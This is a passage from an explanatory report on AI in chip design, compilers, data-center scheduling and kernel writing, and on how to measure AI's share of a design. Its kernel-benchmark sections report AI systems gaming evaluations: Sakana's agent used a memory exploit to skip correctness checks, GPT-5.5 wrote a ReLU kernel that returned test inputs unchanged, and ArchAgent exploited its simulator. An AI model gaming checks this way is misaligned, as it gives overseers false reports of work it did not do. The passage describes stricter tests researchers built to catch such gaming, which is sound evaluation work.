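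MLGO has spread less widely inside LLVM. LLVM's *Machine Learning - Guided Optimization* guide lists learned versions of only these two rules, and developers have to switch them on. The published gains come from ordinary C and C++ software, which mostly runs on general-purpose processors, so they do not speed up an AI chip's kernels.

### A network that predicts run time

For TPUs, Google trained networks to predict how long each version of a kernel will take, so that a search can compare many versions without running them all. Tile size is the simplest case. XLA's hand-written estimate rests on the fact that a TPU can copy the data for one tile while it computes another:

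time = number of tiles × the larger of (copying time per tile, computing time per tile)

Suppose a kernel multiplies two 1,000×1,000 matrices, with one byte per number. An output tile of M rows and N columns needs M rows of the first matrix and N columns of the second. The chip in this example has invented figures to keep the arithmetic simple. It copies 500 bytes per cycle, performs 50,000 multiply-and-add steps per cycle, has room for 1,000,000 bytes per tile and copies the inputs again for each tile. For a 200×200 tile, it copies 400,000 bytes in and 40,000 out, which takes 880 cycles, while the arithmetic takes 800. The estimate uses the larger number, so the 25 tiles take 25 × 880 = 22,000 cycles.

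| Tile | Number of tiles | Copying (cycles) | Computing (cycles) | Estimated total | Total with 100 extra cycles per tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100×100 | 100 | 420 | 200 | 42,000 | 52,000 |
| 200×200 | 25 | 880 | 800 | 22,000 | 24,500 |
| 250×250 | 16 | 1,125 | 1,250 | 20,000 | 21,600 |
| 250×500 | 8 | 1,750 | 2,500 | 20,000 | 20,800 |
| 500×500 | 4 | Does not fit | | | |

Small tiles are slow because the matrix unit waits for data. The formula gives 250×250 and 250×500 tiles the same speed, since in both cases the arithmetic takes longer than the copying. But if the real chip also needs 100 cycles to start each tile, 250×250 is about 4 percent slower. An engineer could add the start-up time to the formula, but real chips have many such effects. Kaufman and colleagues mention stalled instructions, register use and data moving in both directions at once.

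The network learns these effects from measurements. It represents a kernel as a graph of operations, much as AlphaChip represents a netlist, and also takes the tile size as an input. Choosing a tile size only requires ranking the candidates, so training penalises the network when it ranks two tile sizes in the wrong order. The training data came from about 25 million timed runs of kernels from 104 programs.

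The learned model chose tiles better than the hand-written one on some test programs and worse on others. On randomly picked programs, its choices ran 3.7 percent slower than the best possible ones, compared with 6.1 percent for the hand-written model. On programs selected to be unlike the training data, its choices were about 6 percent slower, compared with only 2.3 percent for the hand-written model. The learned model's advantage is more that it is easier to maintain, because engineers can improve it by collecting more data.

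The learned model helped more with fusion, for which XLA had no precise model. Its predictions were off by 4.5 percent on average, compared with 31.1 percent for an adapted version of the tile model. When the autotuner first used the learned model to screen candidates on ordinary processors, one minute of testing on a TPU gave results as good as ten minutes without the screening.

According to *TpuGraphs* (Phothilimthana, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2023), Google's production tile-size autotuner runs daily on the kernels that take up the most time across its TPUs and saves about 2 percent of all TPU compute time. A learned model shortlists the tile sizes that the autotuner tests on real chips, which makes the search about 20 times faster. Because the final choice depends on those tests, a wrong prediction does little harm unless it keeps the best tile size off the shortlist.

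Layouts are harder to predict because changing one affects its neighbours. By tuning whole programs, Google's autotuner has sped up important production models by 10 to 20 percent, but searching over one type of choice for one program usually takes hours. Google released the TpuGraphs dataset to encourage better predictors. Its layout part has 31 million examples, each pairing a program and a set of layouts with the program's running time on a third-generation TPU. The programs average more than 7,700 operations, compared with 40 for the kernels in the tile part.

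On the most varied set of programs, the layout ranked first by the baseline networks released with the dataset ran 11 to 20 percent slower than the best one known. Google Research (2023) then ran a public contest on the data, which drew 616 teams.

### Language models that write the rules

Trofin and colleagues accepted from the start that engineers would not be able to read MLGO's policy, because they expected a neural network to combine more properties than a person could manage in code. If the policy works badly on a program, engineers can retrain it on that program, give it more information or return to the old rule for the affected file. Another option is to have a language model write a new rule as ordinary code, which engineers can read.

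*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve, Google's evolutionary coding system, to rewrite LLVM's inlining rule in C++. The language model proposes the logic but leaves the numerical thresholds blank, and a conventional tuning program tries different values for them. The system rebuilds the compiler with each version, compiles a large program and measures the result. This division cut the share of unusable candidates from over 65 percent to 13 percent, mainly because the tuner can try new numbers without new code from the model.

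Magellan started from a rule that never inlined anything and, in about five hours, beat LLVM's hand-written size rule by more than 5 percent. Across more than ten production programs, its best rule cut size by an average of 8.79 percent, against 8.52 percent for the neural network that Google currently uses. That network was about two years old, so a newly trained one might have done better. Still, a readable rule matched it, which weakens the case for using a less readable neural network.

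The new rule is 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for the hand-written one. Much of the new rule's gain comes from inlining functions that are called from only one place, because the compiler can then delete the original. The length comparison somewhat favors Magellan, since LLVM's rule has to serve speed as well as size, and Chen and colleagues say that a rule with the same scope might not stay so short.

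Speed was much harder to improve. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled at 2.4 percent slower than LLVM's rule. Gemini 3 Pro, starting from scratch, had not beaten LLVM's rule after about a week, but it reached a gain of 0.61 percent when it started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule. That gain is for one program, the Clang compiler, with LLVM's other main speed optimisations switched on. For register allocation, Magellan found a rule that gives every variable the same priority and comes within 0.15 percent of the hand-tuned version, so the elaborate human rule was evidently doing little on that workload.

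Magellan's results for XLA are preliminary. One concerns sharding, which divides a model's arrays among many TPUs. After a week, Magellan's sharding rule scored about as well as the top entries in a 2025 contest on that problem, but it was not yet part of the working compiler.

Chen and colleagues report no production use of Magellan's rules. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update, credits the AlphaEvolve system with "insights" for compiler strategies that reduced software's storage footprint by nearly 9 percent. This probably refers to the same inlining work, but the update does not mention a rollout. Google does use one of AlphaEvolve's tile-size rules in production, for a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini.

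### Fitting jobs onto machines

A job needs both processor cores and memory, and a machine can run out of one while it still has plenty of the other. Suppose a server with 64 cores and 256 gigabytes of memory runs eight jobs that each use 4 cores and 32 gigabytes. The memory is full, so the other 32 cores sit idle. Engineers call such resources stranded. A scheduler can avoid some stranding by mixing memory-heavy jobs with processor-heavy ones, but it has to place each job without knowing which jobs will arrive next.

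Google's cluster manager, Borg, first finds the machines that have room for a job, then ranks them with a scoring function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, started from the function already in use and let the system evolve it. Each candidate ran in a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centers. The winning function is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the job's core requirement divided by the machine's free cores, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs other goals.

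The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so they favour machines whose free cores and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. The following example is for placing a job that needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after placing the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 cores, 16 GB |
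| 5 cores, 80 GB | 0.8 | 0.2 | −5.25 | 1 core, 64 GB |
| 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 cores, 144 GB |

The second machine scores worst because the job would leave it with 64 gigabytes of free memory but only one free core. The emptiest machine scores best, which is more surprising because a common packing strategy is to choose the tightest fit and keep large spaces free. Novikov and colleagues describe the function as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so it might do worse elsewhere.

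The function beat the old one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google rolled it out to its whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout showed that it recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of the fleet's compute, which would otherwise be stranded. In a fleet of a million identical machines, that would equal the capacity of 7,000. According to Google DeepMind, the function had been in production for over a year by May 2025.

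The function accounts only for processor cores and memory, not for TPUs, GPUs, or the links between them, which matter most when placing a large training job. The 0.7 percent is therefore not a gain in AI chip capacity.

### Why Google chose code over a network

Google considered deep reinforcement learning for this task. Novikov and colleagues say the evolved code performed better, though they give no figures for the comparison, and that it was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. These qualities matter because a scheduler affects almost everything a company runs. If jobs start landing on the wrong machines, an engineer can put the numbers into the function above and find out in a minute whether it is responsible. The engineer can also work out in advance how it will handle an unusual job. Neither check would be possible with a neural network, and its behaviour on jobs unlike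 its training data would be hard to predict.

Google does use machine learning inside Borg, but for a narrower purpose. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) describes a model that predicts how long each virtual machine, a rented slice of a server, will keep running. Borg's scoring function uses the predictions to group virtual machines that should finish at about the same time, which frees whole servers. The model updates its prediction while the virtual machine runs. In one example, it predicts that a new virtual machine will last 0.2 days on average, but that one that has already run for a day will last four more days.

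This system has been in production since early 2024. It increased the share of empty servers by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points, and Worah and Maas say one point is typically worth about 1 percent of a cluster's capacity. In some pilots it also reduced stranded processor capacity by about 3 percent and stranded memory by 2 percent.

The model has safeguards that a policy choosing machines directly would lack. Engineers can compare each predicted lifetime with the real one, and later predictions correct earlier errors. Google also built the model into the scheduler's own program, because separate prediction servers would have depended on the scheduler they served. Engineers therefore test and release the model like any other change to Borg.

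### Designing a data center and running one

Borg's scoring function and lifetime model help run data centers that people designed, as does the best-known use of AI in these buildings, cooling control. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its neural networks had cut the energy Google used for cooling by up to 40 percent. The networks predicted how settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers would affect energy use. At first they gave recommendations to human operators. By 2018 the system was controlling the equipment directly, within safety limits set by the operators, who could take back control at any time.

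A controller like this can save a great deal of energy, but it has to work with the pumps and pipes that engineers installed, and operators can switch it off to return to the old settings. Designing a data center means deciding where the racks, cables and cooling equipment go and how the network connects the machines, and undoing those decisions requires rebuilding. None of the Google systems described here made those design decisions.

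## Can AI write faster kernels than experts?

Some AI systems can now beat experts on some kernels. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared kernels written by five language models with expert code on 26 tasks. On average, OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra wrote faster kernels than the experts, while the other four models wrote slower ones. Google and OpenAI also report that AI beat their own engineers' work on particular kernels.

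Unlike MLGO or Borg's scoring function, a language model that writes a kernel can get the calculation wrong, and a kernel that skips part of the calculation looks very fast. A claimed speed-up therefore means little until someone has checked the kernel's output and the baseline it was compared with.

### What makes a kernel fast

Even with the chip at full speed, a kernel takes at least as long as copying its data or doing its arithmetic, whichever is slower. XLA's tile-size estimate uses the same rule. Kernel writers try to speed up the slower of the two, then bring the kernel's running time as close to that minimum as they can.

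The attention step of a language model shows how much data movement a kernel can avoid. It scores every token in a text against the others. For a text of 32,768 tokens, this produces about 1.07 billion scores, or 2.1 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a model repeats this many times in every layer. A simple kernel writes the whole table of scores to slow memory, then reads it back to divide each row by its total. FlashAttention, a 2022 design that many AI companies use, works through the table in tiles. It keeps a running total for each row and rescales its partial result as the total grows, so it never stores the full table.

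The tiles have to fit in on-chip memory, and their best size depends on the chip, as in the compiler examples. The kernel also has to keep thousands of threads busy. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups called warps, and a kernel can give warps different jobs, so that some fetch the next tile while others calculate with the current one.

A kernel's speed also depends on which instructions it uses. A modern Nvidia GPU has general-purpose cores, which process numbers one at a time, and Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of a matrix in one step. A kernel that uses only the general-purpose cores leaves most of the chip's computing capacity unused.

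Lower numerical precision reduces computing time and memory traffic. In TF32 mode, the GPU rounds 32-bit inputs to 19 bits so that its Tensor Cores can process them. This makes some matrix multiplications up to eight times faster, usually with little loss of accuracy.

Sometimes a better algorithm removes much of the work. One task in *D2K-Bench* comes from Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. The kernel takes a matrix X of 4,096 × 11,008 numbers and updates it five times. A direct version does two multiplications with this large matrix per update, ten in all. But each update has the form

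new X = P · X

where P has only 4,096 × 4,096 entries. The expert kernel multiplies several of these smaller matrices together first and applies the product to X once. It restarts partway through to limit rounding errors, so it uses the large matrix four times instead of ten. The method adds some multiplications of small matrices, but each costs only about 37 percent as much as one with the large matrix.

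### The loop that an agent runs

An agent in *D2K-Bench* starts with a description of the operation, the input sizes, and a slow but correct version in PyTorch, a framework many researchers use to write models. The agent writes a kernel, compiles it and submits it. A separate program runs the kernel on test inputs, compares the outputs with PyTorch's and times it on an Nvidia B200 GPU. Because one call can be very short, the program repeats it for at least a second and averages the times.

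The agent reads the results and revises the code. It can also run a profiler, which shows where the GPU spends its time. It has 350 turns, each consisting of one model response and its tool calls. The fastest version that passed every check becomes the agent's entry.

Other systems organise the search differently. AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary search. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, 2026) describes a system that explores several lines of revision at once, so one bad early choice doesn't decide the outcome. All these systems depend on measurements of correctness and speed, and a flaw in either measurement misdirects the search.

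### KernelBench and the hundredfold claim

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of how well AI models write fast kernels. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete model architectures. The score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the model's kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 tasks right, with 30 of those kernels faster than PyTorch and 5 more than twice as fast, its fast_1 is 30 percent and its fast_2 is 5 percent.

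Early scores were low. *AutoSci* (2026), a paper on automating research, summarises the results and gives the best first-attempt fast_1 as 12 percent for single operations, 36 percent for chains of operations and 12 percent for complete architectures. Ten rounds of feedback raised the score of DeepSeek-R1, then a leading open model, to 72 percent on chains. The models rarely used Tensor Cores. Giving them examples of optimised code lowered their scores, because they attempted more ambitious optimisations and broke the kernels.

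In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer". CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Sakana said its program made kernels 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch. Users on X soon tested the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, found a subtle bug in Sakana's code and said the wildly different results from Sakana's two benchmark runs should have been a warning.

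Sakana then admitted that its system had cheated. According to its statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. It had also found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks.

The failure follows from Sakana's method, which was also evolutionary search. A program that avoids the check can skip the calculation and record an enormous speed-up, so the search favours it over programs that do the work. ArchAgent's search exploited its simulator in a similar way. Researchers who see a 100-fold speed-up over PyTorch should therefore suspect the test first, although PyTorch can be slow enough for such a gain to be real.

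### How the tests changed

Sakana closed many of the loopholes it had found, and other researchers tightened KernelBench further. *The FM Agent* (2025) cut the allowed numerical error from 10^−2 to 10^−4. Under the old limit, a kernel could return 1.009 where the right answer was 1. The paper also ran each kernel 32 times before timing it, instead of once, and timed 128 runs instead of 10, which makes a lucky measurement less likely. However, a stricter error limit can also rule out kernels that gain speed by legitimately using lower precision.

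In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined how frontier models passed KernelBench's tests. One task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench's standard test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the same shape as the test's and, if so, returned it unchanged. The output was correct for these inputs, and the kernel scored a 374-fold speed-up without calculating anything.

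To catch such shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues also test each kernel on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. If the original input contains 0.4, the last test feeds in −0.4. A real ReLU returns 0, while GPT‑5.5's kernel would return −0.4 and fail. Large inputs expose overflow, and tiny ones expose mistakes such as dividing by a number close to zero. They keep the input shapes the same because engineers often have good reasons to tune a kernel to one shape. A kernel that passes these tests could still be wrong on other inputs.

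Zhang and colleagues also turned on TF32, a faster mode, in the PyTorch baseline. KernelBench had timed PyTorch without it, although a programmer can enable it with one line of code. A model could therefore beat PyTorch just by calling Nvidia's standard matrix library with TF32 on. With TF32 enabled, PyTorch ran more than 1.5 times faster on 24 percent of the tasks.

Under the old rules, GPT‑5.5's correct kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. With the new tests and baseline, they averaged 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, and none of the other six models did better. These are geometric means, so a kernel twice as fast cancels out one half as fast. On chains of operations, the fairer baseline accounted for nearly all of the drop. Cheating mattered more on single operations, where the hidden tests alone reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17. The dispute over AlphaChip also centred on the choice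 of baseline, and Azalia Mirhoseini, one of AlphaChip's lead developers, is a co-author of both KernelBench papers.

Of GPT‑5.5's correct kernels, 28 percent used more memory at their peak than PyTorch did. This matters because a kernel that is twice as fast but needs three times the memory may crash a large model.

These figures count the best of five attempts at each task, and the models couldn't test or revise their kernels. Agents that could do so scored far higher. *CUDA Agent* (2026) trained a model to write kernels, using reinforcement learning with automatic checks and timings. Its kernels beat PyTorch's compiler on all single operations, all chains of operations and 92 percent of complete architectures, so KernelBench is close to saturated on that measure. But PyTorch's compiler is a general tool, and beating it doesn't show that an agent can match an expert.

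### Agents against expert code

Li and colleagues chose tasks for which widely used software, such as FlashAttention and the model-serving systems vLLM and SGLang, has good expert kernels. They tested each model twice, once with only the task and once with written advice based on the expert's design. The advice covered the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques, but did not include the expert's code. The table converts the models' scores into percentages of the expert kernels' average speed.

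| Source of the kernels | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑6 Astra | 115 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59 | 99 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 56 | 86 |
| GLM‑5.3 | 51 | 58 |
| Kimi K3 | 50 | 59 |
| Plain PyTorch | 2.4 | – |

Without advice, GPT‑6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the test, wrote kernels that ran about twice as fast as GPT‑5.6 Sol's. Both models and Claude Opus 4.8 produced correct kernels for all 26 tasks. GLM‑5.3 and Kimi K3 each failed four or five tasks without advice, and each failure counted as a slow kernel.

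As the PyTorch row shows, the expert kernels were about 42 times as fast as plain PyTorch, so an agent could report a 20-fold speed-up over PyTorch on these tasks and still run at half the experts' speed. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups over PyTorch of 93, 181 and 1,101 times on three kernels used to run large language models. More informatively, all three were also faster than the versions in FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels. The agents used about 1.9 billion tokens, and people wrote none of the CUDA code.

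The comparison in *D2K-Bench* probably favours the agents somewhat. Each agent received timings on the same input sizes used to score it, and only its fastest submission counted. The expert kernels came from software that must serve many users and input sizes. An expert with 350 attempts at these exact sizes might have written faster kernels. Even so, a company often needs a kernel for one model on one chip and can rarely spare an expert for each case.

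When Li and colleagues gave the models the advice in stages, GPT‑6 Astra gained most from the general algorithmic ideas, which suggests that it could carry out a good design more reliably than it could think of one. Low-level techniques helped Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT‑5.6 Sol more than advice on data movement did. All three models also wrote design proposals, which another language model graded. GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 72 out of 100 and GPT‑6 Astra 73, yet Astra's finished kernels were twice as fast. The grades are rough, but the gap in speed between these two models seems to come mostly from how well they turn a design into efficient code.

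Checking for cheating took up much of the evaluation. Li and colleagues scanned the code for calls to existing kernels, inspected the libraries it used, ran it repeatedly on new inputs and reviewed submissions by hand. A kernel that produced correct results but broke a rule counted as incorrect.

### Kernels that companies use

A kernel that does well on a benchmark may not be useful in practice. Brodsky points out that researchers mostly evaluate kernel-writing tools on random inputs and isolated kernels, and that the tools produce separate code that developers have to fit back into a model themselves. Companies' own results come closer to real use, though outsiders can check few of them.

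Google's best-known result came from AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues had it improve the rule that chooses tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. A bad tile size would only have made the kernel slower. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's engineers had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

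AlphaEvolve's work on FlashAttention carried more risk of error because the system edited low-level code that Google's compiler had already optimised for a GPU. It made the kernel 32 percent faster for one important model configuration and sped up the steps that prepare its inputs and outputs by 15 percent. Compiler-generated code is hard to read and edit, so engineers seldom work on it directly. Google tested the numerical results on random inputs during the search, and experts confirmed that the final changes were correct.

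Meta has to support many models on many kinds of chips. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's agents, which search through candidate kernels and consult a store of knowledge about each chip. In one test, they produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and hardware. On production workloads, the kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times faster than the earlier code, and development took hours instead of weeks. A 17-fold gain is possible only if the earlier code fell far short of what the chip could do, so it doesn't show that the agents beat a well-tuned expert kernel.

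Much of the value to Meta comes from having a kernel at all. If one operation in a model has no kernel for a given chip, engineers may have to run that part of the model on other machines, and sending the data over the network adds 10 to 20 milliseconds. An adequate kernel that an agent writes in an afternoon removes that delay, even if an expert could eventually write a better one.

OpenAI had the same need on a larger scale, because Jalapeño was new and had no existing kernels. The first chips arrived from the factory in May 2026. The news site Infobae reports that in one attention test, OpenAI's models raised performance from 0.31 percent of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94 percent in about 40 hours. The gain was about 287 times mainly because the starting point was so poor, much like Modular's four-line kernel for Blackwell.

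The final 88.94 percent is more impressive because it leaves little room for improvement under the assumptions behind the limit. But such limits usually assume a particular algorithm. Li and colleagues abandoned a score of this kind because some Muon kernels ran faster than the supposed minimum time, which was based on the operations in the PyTorch version.

OpenAI also compared AI-written code with its experts' work. On selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT‑OSS, its open-weight model, the AI's versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the existing expert ones. (In a mixture-of-experts block, each token uses only a few of many small networks.) ServeTheHome reports that the AI started from working kernels and that OpenAI validated the gains on the chip itself. This rules out simulator errors, but the expert baseline may still have been weak. OpenAI's engineers had worked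 with the physical chip for only about three months, while programmers have been refining attention kernels for Nvidia's GPUs for years.

Jalapeño may also suit AI agents that write kernels unusually well. Shan and colleagues explain that each core fetches data ahead of time, and that performance depends on requesting the right data at the right moment. People find this hard, but an agent can try many patterns and read detailed traces of each run. The kernels resemble assembly code, and some run to about 3,000 lines. OpenAI checks them for correctness and uses a custom tool to detect errors.

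Engineers guided the early kernels closely but became less involved over time. Later, according to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI's coding system worked without help from the kernel team to write kernels for the form of attention used in DeepSeek's models, which OpenAI had never implemented. Within two months, engineers using the system got three open models that weren't in the chip's original plan to run fast on it. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the models did about as well on a set of school mathematics problems as on Nvidia chips. This test would expose a badly broken kernel, but probably not a small numerical error.

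### From a faster kernel to a faster model

A faster kernel speeds up only the part of the program that uses it. If the kernel takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole program is

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

The part outside the kernel still takes 1 − f, and the kernel now takes f/s. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

AlphaEvolve's Gemini result shows how to use it. The kernel became 1.23 times as fast, and training took 0.99 of its former time, so

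1 − f + f/1.23 = 0.99

f = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.053

The kernel must have taken up about 5 percent of the training time, or 4.3 percent if "23 percent faster" means that its running time fell by 23 percent. Reducing its running time to zero would therefore have cut training time by only about 5 percent.

| Kernel's share of running time | Kernel 1.23 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
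|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.98 |
| 80% | 1.18 | 1.55 | 4.81 |

A 100-fold speedup of a kernel that takes 5 percent of the running time saves less time than a 1.23-fold speedup of one that takes half. A kernel's share of the running time also shrinks as it gets faster, so repeated work on the same kernel saves less and less. Agents can keep reducing the total by moving on to other kernels, since most of a model's running time goes to a fairly small set of them.

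OpenAI notes that its GPT‑OSS figures apply only to the selected blocks. By the same formula, if those blocks took half of the model's running time, the whole model would run 1.2 to 1.29 times as fast. Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño's throughput on whole models more than double at some settings in under two weeks. But the team also spread a model's layers across 32 chips instead of 8 during that time, so better kernels don't explain the whole gain.

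## What would count as "designed primarily by AI"?

OpenAI's models redesigned arithmetic circuits in Jalapeño and wrote many of its kernels, while people chose the architecture and Broadcom handled much of the physical implementation. Whether AI "primarily" designed the chip can depend on which object an analyst judges, how they test AI's contribution to it, and how large they require that contribution to be.

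### Which object to judge

The design being judged can be as small as a line of RTL or as large as the whole stack, from the cluster scheduler down to the transistors. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits. An analyst can credit those circuits entirely to AI but would credit the whole chip to Nvidia's engineers, because the circuits are a small part of it.

AI's share of a chip's RTL depends on whether reused and licensed lines count, and companies reuse or license most of their RTL. If agents write all the new RTL for a chip, and new RTL is a quarter of the total, AI wrote 100 percent of the code written for the project but 25 percent of the code in the chip. If the next chip reuses those lines, AI would count as having written part of its code even if agents wrote nothing new for it.

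Software adds a further problem because it changes after the hardware is installed. A GPU that ran expert-written kernels last year may run AI-written ones today, so any figure for the whole stack needs a date.

### Four tests of AI's contribution

The simplest test is who or what produced the final artefact. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turned a plain-language RISC-V specification into a layout for a very small system-on-chip. The layout passed the final physical checks, and nobody intervened after the start, so AI was clearly the author.

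Companies like to report the share of code AI writes because they can count it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. But this measure gives every line equal weight. Borg's one-line scoring function recovers 0.7 percent of a fleet's compute, while thousands of lines of test code may leave a chip unchanged. OpenAI acknowledges in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the volume of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret.

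The labour test concerns the share of design hours that AI replaced:

labour score = 1 − (hours people worked with AI / hours they would have needed without it)

Nobody observes how many hours the work would have taken without AI, and the agents' running time is a poor substitute. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents therefore accounted for 76 percent of workdays (3.1 of 4.1), but this doesn't show that they did 76 percent of the work. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once in more than half the cases.

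Agents also do work that nobody would have done by hand. If an engineer has agents try 50 versions of a multiplier and would otherwise have tried two, the agents replaced only the labour of trying two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly distinguishes AI's effect on old tasks, its effect on new tasks and the value it adds in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026).

The decisions test classifies a design by who chose its goals and architecture. By this test, VerCore is mostly a human design, because Verkor's 219-word brief fixed its pipeline and target clock speed. Frostbite is mostly an AI design, although people picked its workloads. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and very little of the text that coding agents produce is high-level planning.

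Decisions are hard to score because some matter far more than others. Placing memory close to the cores probably did more for Jalapeño's performance than all its new multipliers. It can also be unclear who decided. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve an agent's work without understanding it. If an architect signs off on the only option an agent proposed, the company's records will list the architect as the decision-maker.

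The counterfactual test compares the result with what would have existed without AI. AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit passes the authorship test but probably fails this one, because synthesis tools later made the same saving on their own. This test comes closest to answering what people usually want to know, but it's the hardest to carry out.

A randomised experiment is the best way to measure how much AI contributes. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a trained model further training. The researchers randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task resembles work on kernels, but the pilot didn't measure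 the speed-up over working without AI.

Comparing work done with and without AI is getting harder. METR (2026) reported in February that its trial of software developers was probably missing the most active AI users, mainly because developers now expect so much from the tools. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed too. The comparison is even harder in chip design, because no company will develop a $400 million chip twice to measure what AI added.

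A cheaper approach is to estimate what people would have charged for the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR did this for a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1 percent of extra speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both since superseded, found gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent in runs that could cost up to $10,000. At METR's rate, which it calls very uncertain, the 1.5 percent gain was worth about $3,750 of human work. A company could price its AI-written kernels the same way.

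Access to a company's records may not settle the question. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### One chip under all four tests

Suppose a company designs an accelerator and keeps good records. All the numbers here are invented.

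- The chip has 4 million lines of RTL, of which 1 million are new. Agents wrote 700,000 of the new lines.
- Engineers worked 180,000 hours. Managers estimate that they would have needed 400,000 without AI.
- The architects logged 20 major decisions. In three of them, the winning option came from an agent.
- The company's previous chip scored 100 for performance per watt, and the new one scores 150. Without AI, the company thinks it would have reached 140 by hiring more engineers, or 115 with the same team and deadline.

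The counterfactual score is the share of the improvement that would disappear without AI. If the company would otherwise have hired people, the score is (150 − 140) / (150 − 100), or 20 percent.

| Test | Score | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship, new RTL only | 70% | Yes |
| Authorship, all RTL | 17.5% | No |
| Labour | 55% | Yes |
| Decisions | 15% | No |
| Counterfactual, company hires more engineers | 20% | No |
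| Counterfactual, same team and deadline | 70% | Yes |

The company could truthfully advertise that AI wrote most of the new code and replaced most of the work, and a critic could just as truthfully reply that people made nearly all the important choices and would have built almost as good a chip anyway. The two counterfactual scores differ only in what they assume the company would have done without AI. Assuming a fixed team and deadline is better for studying how fast chips improve, since skilled chip engineers are hard to hire quickly. Assuming the company would have hired more engineers makes more sense for studying whether AI finds designs that people can't.

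### From scores to a share of compute

To get from single chips to the world's deployed compute, an analyst weights each score:

share = Σ wᵢaᵢ

The weight wᵢ is system i's share of deployed compute, so the weights add up to 1, and aᵢ is the system's score between 0 and 1 under the chosen test. To calculate the weights, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, converts chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 GPU. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. In a fleet of 1 million of these TPUs and 2.3 million H100s, TPUs therefore account for half the compute but only 30 percent of the chips.

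Many claims about AI-designed chips are yes-or-no claims. For these, the analyst sets a threshold t and counts each system as 1 if its score is at least t and as 0 otherwise:

share = Σ wᵢ, over the systems with aᵢ ≥ t

The two versions can give very different answers for the same fleet, as another invented example shows.

| System | Part of compute (w) | Score (a) | w × a | Counts at t = 0.4 | Counts at t = 0.5 | Counts at t = 0.7 |
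|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Share | | | 37% | 50% | 30% | 0% |

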